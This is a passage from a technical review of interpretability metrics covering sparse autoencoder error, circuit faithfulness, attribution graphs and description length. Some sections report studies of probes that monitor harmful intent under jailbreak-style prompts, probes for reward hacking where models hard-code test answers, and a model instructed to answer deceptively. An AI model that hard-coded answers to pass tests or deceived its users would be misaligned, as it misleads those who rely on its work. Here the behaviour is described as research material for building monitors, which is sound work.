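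Deshpande shows that even when all readouts are treated equally, a reconstruction that can keep only a fixed number of directions does best by keeping those with the most variance. Preserving a weak direction therefore requires deciding in advance that it is important. In an experiment on artificial data, naming a group of weak features to protect reduced the distortion of their readouts by about a quarter without increasing the reconstruction error. This does not help someone checking a model for unknown dangers, because they don't know which features to name.

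### Probes for harmful intent

Reading a flag shows only that the information is present. The model might never use it, or might use it without doing anything unsafe as a result. To show that the model does use it, researchers have to change the information and observe a change in the model's output. To show that the information drives unsafe behaviour, they have to find that the behaviour depends on it.

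In the most direct safety test so far, reported in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind checked whether SAEs preserve what a model represents about harmful intent. They trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of a vector's entries, to recognize when a user was asking Gemma 2 9B for something harmful. They labeled each prompt by whether the request was harmful, not by whether the model refused it.

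The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. Some of the harmful prompts also contained *jailbreaks*, text designed to get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Additional harmless prompts were made to look harmful, for example by asking how many words a dangerous request contained. There were 4,046 training prompts and 1,014 similar ones for testing.

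Another 3,850 prompts came from different collections and used different jailbreaks and disguises, such as asking for synonyms of the words in a dangerous request. These prompts were *out of distribution*, meaning they differed systematically from the training prompts. A safety monitor has to work on such prompts because attackers keep inventing new ones.

The researchers compared probes trained on the raw activations, on small sets of SAE features and on the SAE's full reconstructions. They scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A probe that guesses at random would score 0.5.

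| Input to the probe | Training prompts | Similar prompts | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| *Score lost with Gemma Scope reconstructions* | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| *Score lost with reconstructions from SAEs fine-tuned on chats* | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On familiar prompts, the reconstructions seemed to lose almost nothing. On new prompts, the probe's score fell to about 0.95, meaning it put about one pair in 20 in the wrong order, compared with one in 1,000 when it used raw activations. Extra training on chats closed only about a fifth of this gap.

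Probes on SAE features had a similar weakness. A single feature couldn't reliably separate even the training prompts. Probes with a moderate number of features, up to about 20, did nearly as well as probes on the raw activations on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones. The team had expected the opposite, since a probe with few features is less able to pick up accidental patterns.

A theorem in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) suggests how this could happen. The paper models a behaviour as a stable cue, such as certain words, plus variation spread over many dimensions. When the two occur together, sparse coding tends to keep the cue and suppress the variation. A probe on the reconstructions could then do well on prompts with the usual cue but worse on prompts without it. The theorem is about an idealized SAE, and nobody has shown that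 it explains the DeepMind result, but it is consistent with the small loss on familiar prompts and the larger one on new prompts.

The experiment is good but indirect evidence that the error contains information about harmful intent. The reconstructions might still contain all the information needed to detect it, and the probe might have learned from its training prompts to rely on something else. It would help to settle this to train a probe on the error vector, or to retrain the reconstruction probe on the new prompts and see whether it reaches 0.999.

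Smith and colleagues thought there were probably several causes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some altogether, and it may represent misleading patterns just as well as the real ones. They decided to give SAE research a lower priority, citing this experiment and negative results from other groups. One of those results came from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which found that SAE probes did not consistently beat simple alternatives across 113 classification tasks.

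### What defenders of SAEs replied

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that probes on a few features don't test whether an SAE is complete. He thought that even if an SAE broke activations into understandable features "with nothing missing", probes on those features might not generalize much better than ordinary ones. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which is a claim about classification, not SAEs.

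This objection is fair for the probes on a few features, but it doesn't apply to the probes on full reconstructions. If a reconstruction were missing nothing, it would equal the activation, and a probe on it would score the same as a probe on the activation.

Another participant in the same discussion pointed out that the model's own concept might differ slightly from the benchmark's definition of harmful intent, so an SAE could represent the model's concept faithfully and still do badly on the benchmark. The commenter suggested predicting something the model does, such as refusing a request, instead of a label that people chose, which would be a better test of an explanation of the model. But the raw activations contained enough information to predict the benchmark's labels almost perfectly, so the reconstructions lost some of that information, even if it doesn't correspond to the model's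 own concept of harmful intent.

Peng and colleagues accept that a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. They argue that the negative results all concern concepts the researcher specified in advance, whereas SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. For instance, researchers have used SAEs to find which themes predict how many people click on a headline.

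That is a good reason to keep using SAEs. The DeepMind team also found theirs useful for discovering that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, a flaw they then removed from the data. But searching the SAE's features can't find a dangerous concept that exists only in the error.

### Whether the model uses what the error contains

Engels and colleagues added either the linearly predictable part of the error or the nonlinear part back to the autoencoder's reconstruction, then ran the rest of Gemma 2 9B on the result. Each part recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to its size, so the later layers depend on both when predicting ordinary text, including the part that is harder to interpret. The experiment measured average loss on general text, so it doesn't show which information the model used or whether any of it was relevant to safety.

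*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) found that about 75% of the variance of a direction associated with policy compliance fell in the SAE's error, compared with 16% for refusal. The compliance direction was easy to find, but removing it from the activations did not change the model's behaviour, which suggests that the behaviour doesn't depend on it.

The other study concerns *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task properly. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe that distinguishes correct code from code with hard-coded answers, which passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones. A linear probe's score divides exactly between the reconstruction and the error:

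$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \hat{x} + w \cdot (x - \hat{x}),$$

where $w$ holds the probe's weights. The error supplied 74% of the probe's margin and the reconstruction supplied 26%. Anyone who interpreted this probe by listing the SAE features it depends on would miss most of what it reads.

The 74% is a share of the score, not of the information. For example, if the reconstruction supplied 26% of the margin on every program, its contribution would always have the right sign and could classify every program correctly by itself. The split also doesn't show whether the model uses the same direction when it writes code.

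The main experiment in the same paper shows how much SAE features' effect on a probe can differ from their effect on the model's answers. Tiwari and colleagues instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer factual questions deceptively. Removing the direction that a truth probe reads changed 18% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing the 16 SAE features most closely aligned with the probe changed only about 7%. Removing a different set of 16, chosen because the model's output was also sensitive to them, changed 12%, although it moved the probe's score less than a third as much.

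The model does use some of what the truth probe reads, but that doesn't make those features the source of the deception. Removing them made the model more inclined to say "false" without making it more honest. Of 800 answers, 86 changed from "true" to "false" and only 4 changed the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

These edits involved features in the dictionary. To show that an SAE's error causes reward hacking, one would have to alter the error while the model writes code and find that the model hard-codes fewer answers. One would also have to check that an equally large, realistic change to the activations doesn't have the same effect. None of the studies above reports such a result.

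## Scoring circuits and attribution graphs

The scores for a sparse autoencoder describe one place in a network, whereas a circuit covers the whole path from input to output, though usually for a single behaviour. Researchers who propose a circuit are claiming that a few components carry out the behaviour and that the others don't matter for it. They test this by ablating everything outside the circuit and checking whether the network still produces the behaviour. This test is easier to pass than causal scrubbing because it doesn't check whether each component computes what it is supposed to.

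### Three criteria for a circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". They identified a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from "John", and *name mover heads* copy the remaining name to the output.

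A logit is the score a model gives a token before it turns the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured performance by the *logit difference*, the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. Let $F(M)$ be the average logit difference of the whole model $M$, and $F(C)$ the average when only the heads in the circuit $C$ run normally. The other heads get mean ablation, with averages from sentences that contain three different names and so have no correct answer. There are three criteria:

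- *Faithfulness*: the circuit alone performs like the model, so $|F(M)-F(C)|$ is small.
- *Completeness*: the two still match after losing the same components. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, $|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$ is small.
- *Minimality*: every component $v$ is needed. For some set $K$, removing $v$ as well as $K$ changes the circuit's performance a lot, so $|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$ is large.

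The model's average logit difference was 3.56 and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. Every component also passed the minimality test, though for some the change was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

Completeness is harder to pass because faithfulness is the case where $K$ is empty. Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms, and either one alone produces a logit difference of 4. A circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful. Removing that mechanism from both the circuit and the model reduces the circuit's logit difference to 0 but leaves the model's at 4, which shows that the circuit is missing the second mechanism.

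GPT-2 has this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit.

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Removing random subsets or whole groups of similar heads produced only small mismatches. But a greedy search, which chose components one at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible, found subsets with a mismatch of up to 3.09, or 87% of the intact model's logit difference.

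Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that lower the correct name's score. It came within 0.1 of the model, closer than the full circuit did, so faithfulness alone would have favoured it despite its known omissions. Removing components at random or in groups easily showed that it was incomplete, while the greedy search found similarly large mismatches in both circuits.

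The 87% also includes whatever the MLPs contributed, since they all kept running. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task.

### Scores above 100%

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular words, but measured the 87% score by ablating whole heads. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, instead ablated the connections outside the circuit, which is closer to the original hypothesis, and the median score rose to well over 100%.

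The ablated model therefore preferred the correct name more strongly than the intact model did, which is also a mismatch. The ablation must have removed something that normally weakens this preference.

The score fell when Miller and colleagues ablated at every word rather than only at the words the circuit leaves out, and it rose when they calculated the mean for mean ablation over more sentences. No two of the seven earlier circuit studies they compared had used the same method.

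The score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Dividing first gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found single sentences with scores in the tens of thousands of per cent, and concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

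"Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust" argues that the choice of ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform. One example is a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that reports what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the position of each character. This connection looks unnecessary under resampling, which copies in activations from another input and so leaves the positions unchanged, but it looks essential under zero ablation, which erases them. Three automated methods had seemed unable to recover the correct circuit, but they used resampling while the reference circuit assumed zero ablation. When the reference circuit matched the ablation, all three recovered it perfectly.

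The ablation baseline affects what a circuit's faithfulness score measures, which is a strong reason to report the two together. For GPT-2, mean ablation preserves the information that a name should come next, so the 87% faithfulness score covers how the model chooses between Mary and John, but not how it knows to output a name.

### Later tests and benchmarks

A circuit's score can depend more on the sentences used to test it than on those used to find it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used an automated method to find a circuit for each of four variants of the same task, each with 5% of GPT-2's connections. All four circuits scored higher on sentences that mention the answer second ("John and Mary") than on those that mention it first. Even the circuit found on answer-first sentences scored 0.20 on answer-second sentences and −0.12 on answer-first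 ones.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) distinguishes two ways of ablating. The stricter one keeps only the connections in the circuit. The more permissive one keeps all of a component's outgoing connections if at least one of them is in the circuit, so information can leak along routes outside the circuit.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, fixes the replacement inputs and the metrics so that researchers can compare methods for finding circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on MIB that scored methods by the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so a method couldn't win by doing well at only one size. Fixed rules make the comparisons fair, but they don't determine which ablation is right for a given explanation.

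The statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* provide some evidence that the criteria are reasonable. Circuits that researchers had hard-coded into a model met the criteria well, while circuits discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) builds circuits from SAE features instead of attention heads. Its faithfulness score is the same kind of ratio as loss recovered, but it replaces the loss with how much higher the model scores the right answer than the wrong one, and its baseline is the model with everything mean-ablated. To test completeness, the paper computes the faithfulness of everything outside the circuit, which should be 0 if the circuit is complete. This is Wang and colleagues' test with the whole circuit removed, so it covers only one of millions of possible subsets.

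About 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance on matching verbs to their subjects, and about 500 accounted for most of Gemma-2-2B's. These figures leave out the first third of each circuit, which mostly processes specific words. The nodes also include SAE errors, and removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the models. To get circuits small enough to label by hand, Marks and colleagues used 86 and 223 nodes, and each circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

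### Anthropic's attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains a model's computation on one prompt at a time. It uses a *transcoder*, which resembles an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the MLP. In the paper's *cross-layer* version, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

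The *replacement model* is the original model with every MLP's output replaced by the transcoder's prediction. For an 18-layer model and a transcoder with 10 million features, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. The test was harder than usual because it included only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Errors also build up, because a mistake in one layer changes the input to the next.

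*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but on different prompts, so the two figures aren't comparable. Agreement on the top token also doesn't test most of the output. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (2026), Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues found that a small part of a model, mostly in the early layers, can reproduce the most likely part of its output distribution.

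Ameisen and colleagues build a *local replacement model* to match the original model more closely on a particular prompt. They run the original model on that prompt, record the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction, and add these differences back as *error nodes*, one for each layer and token. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values on that prompt.

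The local replacement model's output equals the original model's exactly, but only by construction, as with the completeness axiom for attributions. The amount of computation that runs through the error nodes still varies.

An *attribution graph* displays this computation. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. Each edge is the direct linear effect of one node on another. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones.

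### The replacement and completeness scores

To score a graph, one first takes the absolute value of every edge and scales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Let $A_{v,u}$ be the resulting share of node $v$'s input that comes from node $u$. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and the total influence of one node on another is the sum over all paths between them:

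$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I.$$

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, describe the two scores in these terms. The *replacement score* is the share of the influence on the output $t$ that starts at the prompt's tokens and reaches $t$ without involving an error node:

$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{e\,\in\,\text{tokens}} B_{t,e}.$$

All influence starts at either a token or an error node, so the rest comes from errors. The *completeness score* looks at one node at a time:

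$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v w_v c_v}{\sum_v w_v}.$$

Here $c_v$ is the share of node $v$'s input that comes from tokens and features, and $w_v$ is the node's influence on the output. The sums run over the nodes that have inputs, and the output has weight 1.

For example, a model can complete "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" by way of a "Texas" feature and a "say Austin" feature. In a 2025 review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, report this route in Gemma-2-2B, along with a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin. Here is a simplified graph with one error node and invented percentages:

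| Node | Input from "Dallas" | Input from features | Input from the error node | Influence on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.6 |
| "Say Austin" feature | 0% | 75% | 25% | 0.8 |
| Output "Austin" | 20% | 80% | 0% | 1 |

The shortcut contributes 0.2 to the replacement score. The longer route contributes 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.48, for a total of 0.68. The completeness score is

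$$\frac{0.6\times 0.8 + 0.8\times 0.75 + 1\times 1}{0.6+0.8+1} \approx 0.87.$$

The replacement score is lower than the completeness score because errors accumulate along a path. If a path has five steps and each node on it gets 10% of its input from errors, completeness is 90%, but the replacement score is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

Path length also helps to explain Anthropic's results. On a prompt about examiner interviews, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. On another prompt, the average path was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate ones.

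Shorter paths are easier to read, but they may not match the model's actual computation. When Ameisen and colleagues used a separate transcoder for each layer, they saw "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other over many layers. The cross-layer version merged the repeated features and hid this pattern. If the original model works this way, the cross-layer graph is less accurate on this point, despite its better score.

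### What changes the scores

Zhuo and colleagues compared ways of limiting the number of active features in cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3-8B. These are averages over 100 prompts for three of them:

| Limit on active features | Active features per token | Unexplained variance | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned thresholds | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Same number in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
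| Fixed total, shared among layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The transcoder with learned thresholds left the most variance unexplained but did better than the second transcoder on both graph scores. Zhuo and colleagues attribute its replacement score to its larger number of active features, which means influence has more paths around the errors. Both scores count a feature as explained even if no one knows what it represents.

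A closer match to the original output doesn't guarantee a better graph either. Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned transcoders for GPT-2 to imitate the model's predictions. The KL divergence improved from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score worsened from 0.723 to 0.705.

*CLT-Forge* (2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Scores from different studies may not be directly comparable, because the prompts affect them. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), both scores rose as conversations got longer, though the study does not establish why.

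These scores are for full graphs, which are far too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues prune them and count the removed nodes as errors. For one prompt about an acronym, completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27.

They then group similar features by hand and draw a simpler diagram of the most interesting parts. They deliberately don't score these diagrams, which often leave out dull but necessary steps. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses versions of the two scores that credit only features in a labelled group. These versions better estimate how much a reader of the diagram understands.

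### Errors without causes, and graphs for one prompt

Researchers can't trace a computation back past an error node, because no edges lead into it. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request, written with scrambled spelling, for malware. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Lindsey and colleagues say that in many cases error nodes keep them from tracing the important circuits.

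The scores also miss some gaps. When an induction head completes a second mention of "Aunt Sally", the graph shows that the model predicted "Sally" from the earlier "Sally", but not why the head attended there, because the attention patterns are frozen. No error node marks this omission, so even a graph with a perfect score could leave out the main mechanism. The interpretability platform Neuronpedia now offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B with added nodes for attention, based on work by the OpenMOSS group.

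The error correction also applies only to the prompt that produced it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the errors depend on the input, so the local replacement model behaves identically to the original only on that prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues tested how quickly the two models diverge by making the same small change inside both. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4, and the differences grew considerably over further layers. The researchers also warn that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a different function from the MLPs' and so fail on unfamiliar inputs.

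Lindsey and colleagues compare attribution graphs to execution traces. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. Other research suggests that models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry, whereas attribution graphs of the same task show something like a lookup table.

Building circuits from the model's own neurons avoids error nodes, because neurons need no reconstruction. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* repeated one of Anthropic's case studies this way and got similar results. However, neurons are harder to interpret and may be needed in larger numbers. In Marks and colleagues' experiments, explaining half of Pythia-70M's performance took about 1,500 neurons.

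## Description length: counting the bits in an explanation and its errors

Loss recovered and the scores for circuits and attribution graphs do not depend directly on the size of the explanation. A dictionary with 10 million features can outscore one with 10,000 only because it has more features to choose from. In the extreme case, someone could "explain" a language model with a table that lists every test passage beside the model's predictions for it. Replacing the model with the table would recover 100% of the loss without revealing anything about how the model works.

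The minimum description length principle (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, also counts the length of the explanation, adding it to the length of the corrections. A lookup table of the network's predictions needs no corrections, but stating it takes as many bits as listing the predictions, so it is no better than having no explanation.

### A sparse autoencoder as a code

In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) apply this principle to SAEs. They imagine sending a model's activations to a friend who will accept a certain amount of error. For each token, the sender transmits which features are active and how strongly. The sender also transmits the decoder once, so that the friend can reconstruct the activations.

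Picking out one of $D$ features takes $\log_2 D$ bits, and stating its strength takes $B$ bits. If $L_0$ features are active, then

$$\text{bits per token} \approx L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

Using fewer active features at the same error usually requires a wider dictionary, so $L_0$ falls while $\log_2 D$ rises. The shortest code typically has an intermediate dictionary width.

Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate this with a public SAE for GPT-2 that has 25,000 features, about 65 of them active on each token. They allow 7 bits per number:

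| What the sender transmits for each token | Bits |
|---|---|
| Active SAE features | 1,405 |
| All 768 numbers in the activation | 5,376 |
| One entry in a table of all possible 128-token passages | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the table, but that figure comes from multiplying the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them. With the correct figure, the lookup table takes fewer bits than sending the activations directly, because the formula leaves out the decoder, which would need a separate entry for each of $50{,}257^{128}$ passages. An ordinary SAE's decoder has a fixed size that matters less as the number of tokens grows, but the decoder would make up nearly all of a lookup table's description length.

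To choose an SAE, Ayonrinde and colleagues first set a maximum error. They train SAEs of different widths that stay within this limit, round the feature strengths as coarsely as it allows, and pick the SAE with the shortest code. They tested this on images of handwritten digits, where rounding to about 5 bits hardly changed the error. SAEs with many active features learned dots and small fragments, while very wide SAEs with few active features learned something close to whole digits from the dataset. The SAE with the shortest code learned pen strokes that appear in several different digits.

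The result is encouraging because strokes are a sensible way to divide up digits. But these SAEs encoded the images themselves rather than a network's activations, and nobody knows in advance the right way to divide up a language model's activations.

### When a wider dictionary pays

Holding the error fixed avoids having to convert error into bits. To compare SAEs with different amounts of error, one can also count the bits needed to correct each SAE's errors.

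Suppose the errors follow a Gaussian distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, and the sender rounds them to steps of size $\delta$, much smaller than a typical error. Correcting each number then takes about

$$\tfrac12 \log_2\!\left(2\pi e\,\sigma^2/\delta^2\right)$$

bits. Halving the variance saves half a bit per number, whatever the step size. For an activation with 768 dimensions, that is 384 bits per token.

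Two SAEs might each use 32 features per token and 8 bits per strength. With a dictionary of $2^{14}$ features (about 16,000), encoding a token's features takes 32 × (14 + 8) = 704 bits. With $2^{20}$ features (about a million), it takes 32 × (20 + 8) = 896 bits. To give a shorter total description, the wider dictionary therefore has to shorten the corrections by more than 192 bits per token, which means reducing the error variance by more than 29%. Raising explained variance from 80% to 85% would not be enough, but raising it to 90% would.

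The description length also includes the dictionary. At 8 bits per number, each feature's direction takes 6,144 bits, so the narrow dictionary takes about 0.1 billion bits and the wide one about 6.4 billion. If the wide dictionary halves the error variance, it saves a net 192 bits per token and makes up for its extra size after about 33 million tokens. If it reduces the variance by only 30%, it saves a net of less than 6 bits per token and needs more than a billion tokens to make up for its extra size.

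The GPT-2 SAE does less well by the same calculation. Its 1,405-bit description explains 93% of the variance, while the 5,376-bit description of the full activation is exact except for rounding. If the remaining 7% is spread evenly over all dimensions, correcting the SAE's errors takes about 1,473 fewer bits than sending the activation from scratch. But sending the features takes 1,405 bits, so the net saving is only 68 bits, or about 1%.

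This estimate is rough. A code that gives common features shorter names would make the SAE look better, while errors concentrated in the low-variance directions, which SAEs tend to reconstruct poorly, would make it look worse. But the estimate suggests that most of the SAE's apparent compression comes from accepting its errors.

### Feature splitting

As dictionaries get larger, SAEs often replace one feature with several narrower ones. This is called *feature splitting*. Some splits draw a useful new distinction, but others produce dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts. Sparsity encourages both kinds, because one narrow feature can replace several general ones.

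Ayonrinde and colleagues analyse a simple case with two yes-or-no features, A and B. An SAE can represent them separately and activate both when they occur together, or it can learn three features that never activate together: A alone, B alone, and A with B. The second option always has fewer active features on average, but its code isn't always shorter.

For example, suppose A and B each occur on 10% of tokens. The table gives the average number of bits needed to record which features are present, coding each feature separately:

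| How often A and B occur together | Two features | Three features |
|---|---|---|
| On 1% of tokens, as expected by chance | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| On 8% of tokens | 0.938 | 0.685 |

The combined feature makes the code longer when A and B are independent and shorter when they usually occur together. A split is therefore acceptable under description length when the combination is common enough to justify a separate feature.

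Minimizing bits can also favour an arrangement that sparsity would rule out. Every bird is an animal, so a code can first record whether an animal is present and, only if one is, record whether it is a bird. This takes fewer bits than separate features for "bird" and "other animal", even though two features are active whenever a bird is present.

### Describing the weights

An SAE describes activations, which are the results of a computation. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for a short description of the weights a network uses on each input. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers, removing that fact's contribution to the weights should make no difference on inputs that don't involve it.

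*Attribution-based parameter decomposition* (APD) splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. As few components as possible should be needed on any one input, and each should be simple, meaning low in rank. A rank-one matrix reads from a single direction and writes to a single direction, and a rank-two matrix is the sum of two rank-one matrices.

For one input, the ideal description length is

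$$\sum_{\text{active components } c} \left(\log_2 C + \alpha\, r_c\right),$$

where $C$ is the number of components, $r_c$ is the total rank of component $c$ over all layers, and $\alpha$ is the number of bits of precision. The first term names the component, and the second charges for its complexity.

With 1,024 components and 8 bits of precision, describing an active rank-one component takes 10 + 8 = 18 bits. Two active components take 36 bits, but merging them into one rank-two component reduces the total to 26. The merged component also takes 26 bits when only one half is needed, rather than 18, so merging shortens the average description only if both halves are active on more than 44% of the inputs that use either. At 32 bits of precision, this threshold rises to 76%. The number of mechanisms the method finds in a network can therefore depend on the precision.

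Minimizing this sum directly would require testing every combination of components, so APD instead uses gradients to estimate which components matter on each input. It then runs the network on only the most important ones and trains them to reproduce the original output.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One network represented 40 features in 10 dimensions. APD's components pointed in almost the same directions as the true weights (average cosine similarity 0.996) but were about 6% too short. Another network computed 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. APD found a component for each function, though some components also contained part of a second function. APD also found components that spanned two layers. But it needed careful tuning, especially of the number of components allowed to be active.

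*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made the method use less compute and depend less on the choice of hyperparameters. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one parts and trains a second network to predict which parts each input needs. During training, the other parts are weakened by random amounts, and the output is required to stay the same. This almost eliminated the errors in the lengths of the learned parts.

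The newer method also contradicted one of APD's results. In the network with 50 neurons, APD had divided the output matrix into 100 components, one for each function, but the new method found a single mechanism of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the earlier result to a poor choice for the number of active components. That wrong result had looked plausible even though the toy network was built for testing such methods. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a variant called *local loss landscape decomposition*, which looks for directions in weight space by reconstructing gradients instead of weights.

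### From toy networks to a language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, splitting its 24 attention and MLP matrices into rank-one parts. An average of 205 of the 9,972 parts in use mattered at each token.

Counting only the active parts would again allow a lookup table. One could invent a separate component for every training input, each producing the right output on its own, and add a final component so that they all sum to the original weights. Each input would need only one component, so its description would be short, but the components would be unrelated to the network's real mechanisms.

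To exclude this, the method requires the output to stay the same when any combination of the unneeded parts is removed, fully or partially. The lookup table fails because leaving some of the other inputs' components switched on would change the output. During training, an adversary searches for the combinations that change the output most.

The same requirement discourages feature splitting. When the researchers varied the number of available parts by a factor of eight, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, excluding parts active less than once per million tokens. In transcoders, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

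Another part of the training objective comes from counting bits. Rounding errors in a frequently used component do damage on more inputs, so that component needs greater precision. If the damage grows with the square of the rounding error, a component used four times as often needs one more bit per number. The objective therefore favors separating two unrelated mechanisms that happen to fit in the same rank-one matrix.

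The decomposition is still far from complete. The table shows how well the model predicts text with different parts running, and how far through its own training the original model reached the same loss:

| Parts running | Loss in nats | Share of training completed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the rank-one parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed parts, with the others weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
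| Needed parts only | 2.94 | 12% |

The adversary can find much worse combinations. With 20 steps of search, those it found changed the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83 nats, and with 160 steps, by 25 nats. Giving all 50,277 tokens the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8 nats, so removing supposedly unneeded parts can distort the predictions far more than replacing them with a uniform guess.

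Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a good decomposition must survive every such attack. In a network with many overlapping mechanisms, the inactive ones each add a little noise that normally cancels out, but an adversary can keep only the noise that pushes in one direction. They suggest requiring only enough robustness to cover the changes people would realistically make to a model. That standard is reasonable for editing, but they don't know how much robustness is needed to combine explanations of single inputs into an explanation of the whole model.

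### The choice of code

All these results depend on how one writes the description, though sometimes the choice doesn't change a comparison. The SAE formula includes bits for the order of the 32 active features, although the order carries no information. Ignoring the order saves about 118 bits per token for both of the dictionaries compared above, so they still differ by 192 bits.

The number of bits used for each feature's strength can also reverse the ranking. Suppose a narrow SAE with $2^{14}$ features needs 40 active features to match the error of a wide SAE with $2^{20}$ features and 32 active. At 8 bits per strength, the narrow SAE has the shorter code (880 bits against 896), but at 16 bits the wide one does (1,152 against 1,200).

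A code can also favour a particular kind of explanation. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with dictionaries whose features are grouped into blocks that activate as a whole. Picking 32 separate features out of 16,384 takes about 330 bits, while picking 8 blocks of 4 from the same dictionary takes about 81. Blocks are less flexible, so they may need more active features to reach the same error. At a fixed error, the description was shortest with blocks of 2 to 4 features.

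Grünwald responds to the charge that description length is arbitrary. The shortest descriptions of the same data in two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most a constant, which becomes unimportant with enough data. But no algorithm can find the shortest program for every dataset. This is why MDL can rank explanations but can't show that one is complete, whereas surprise accounting sets a target for the total.

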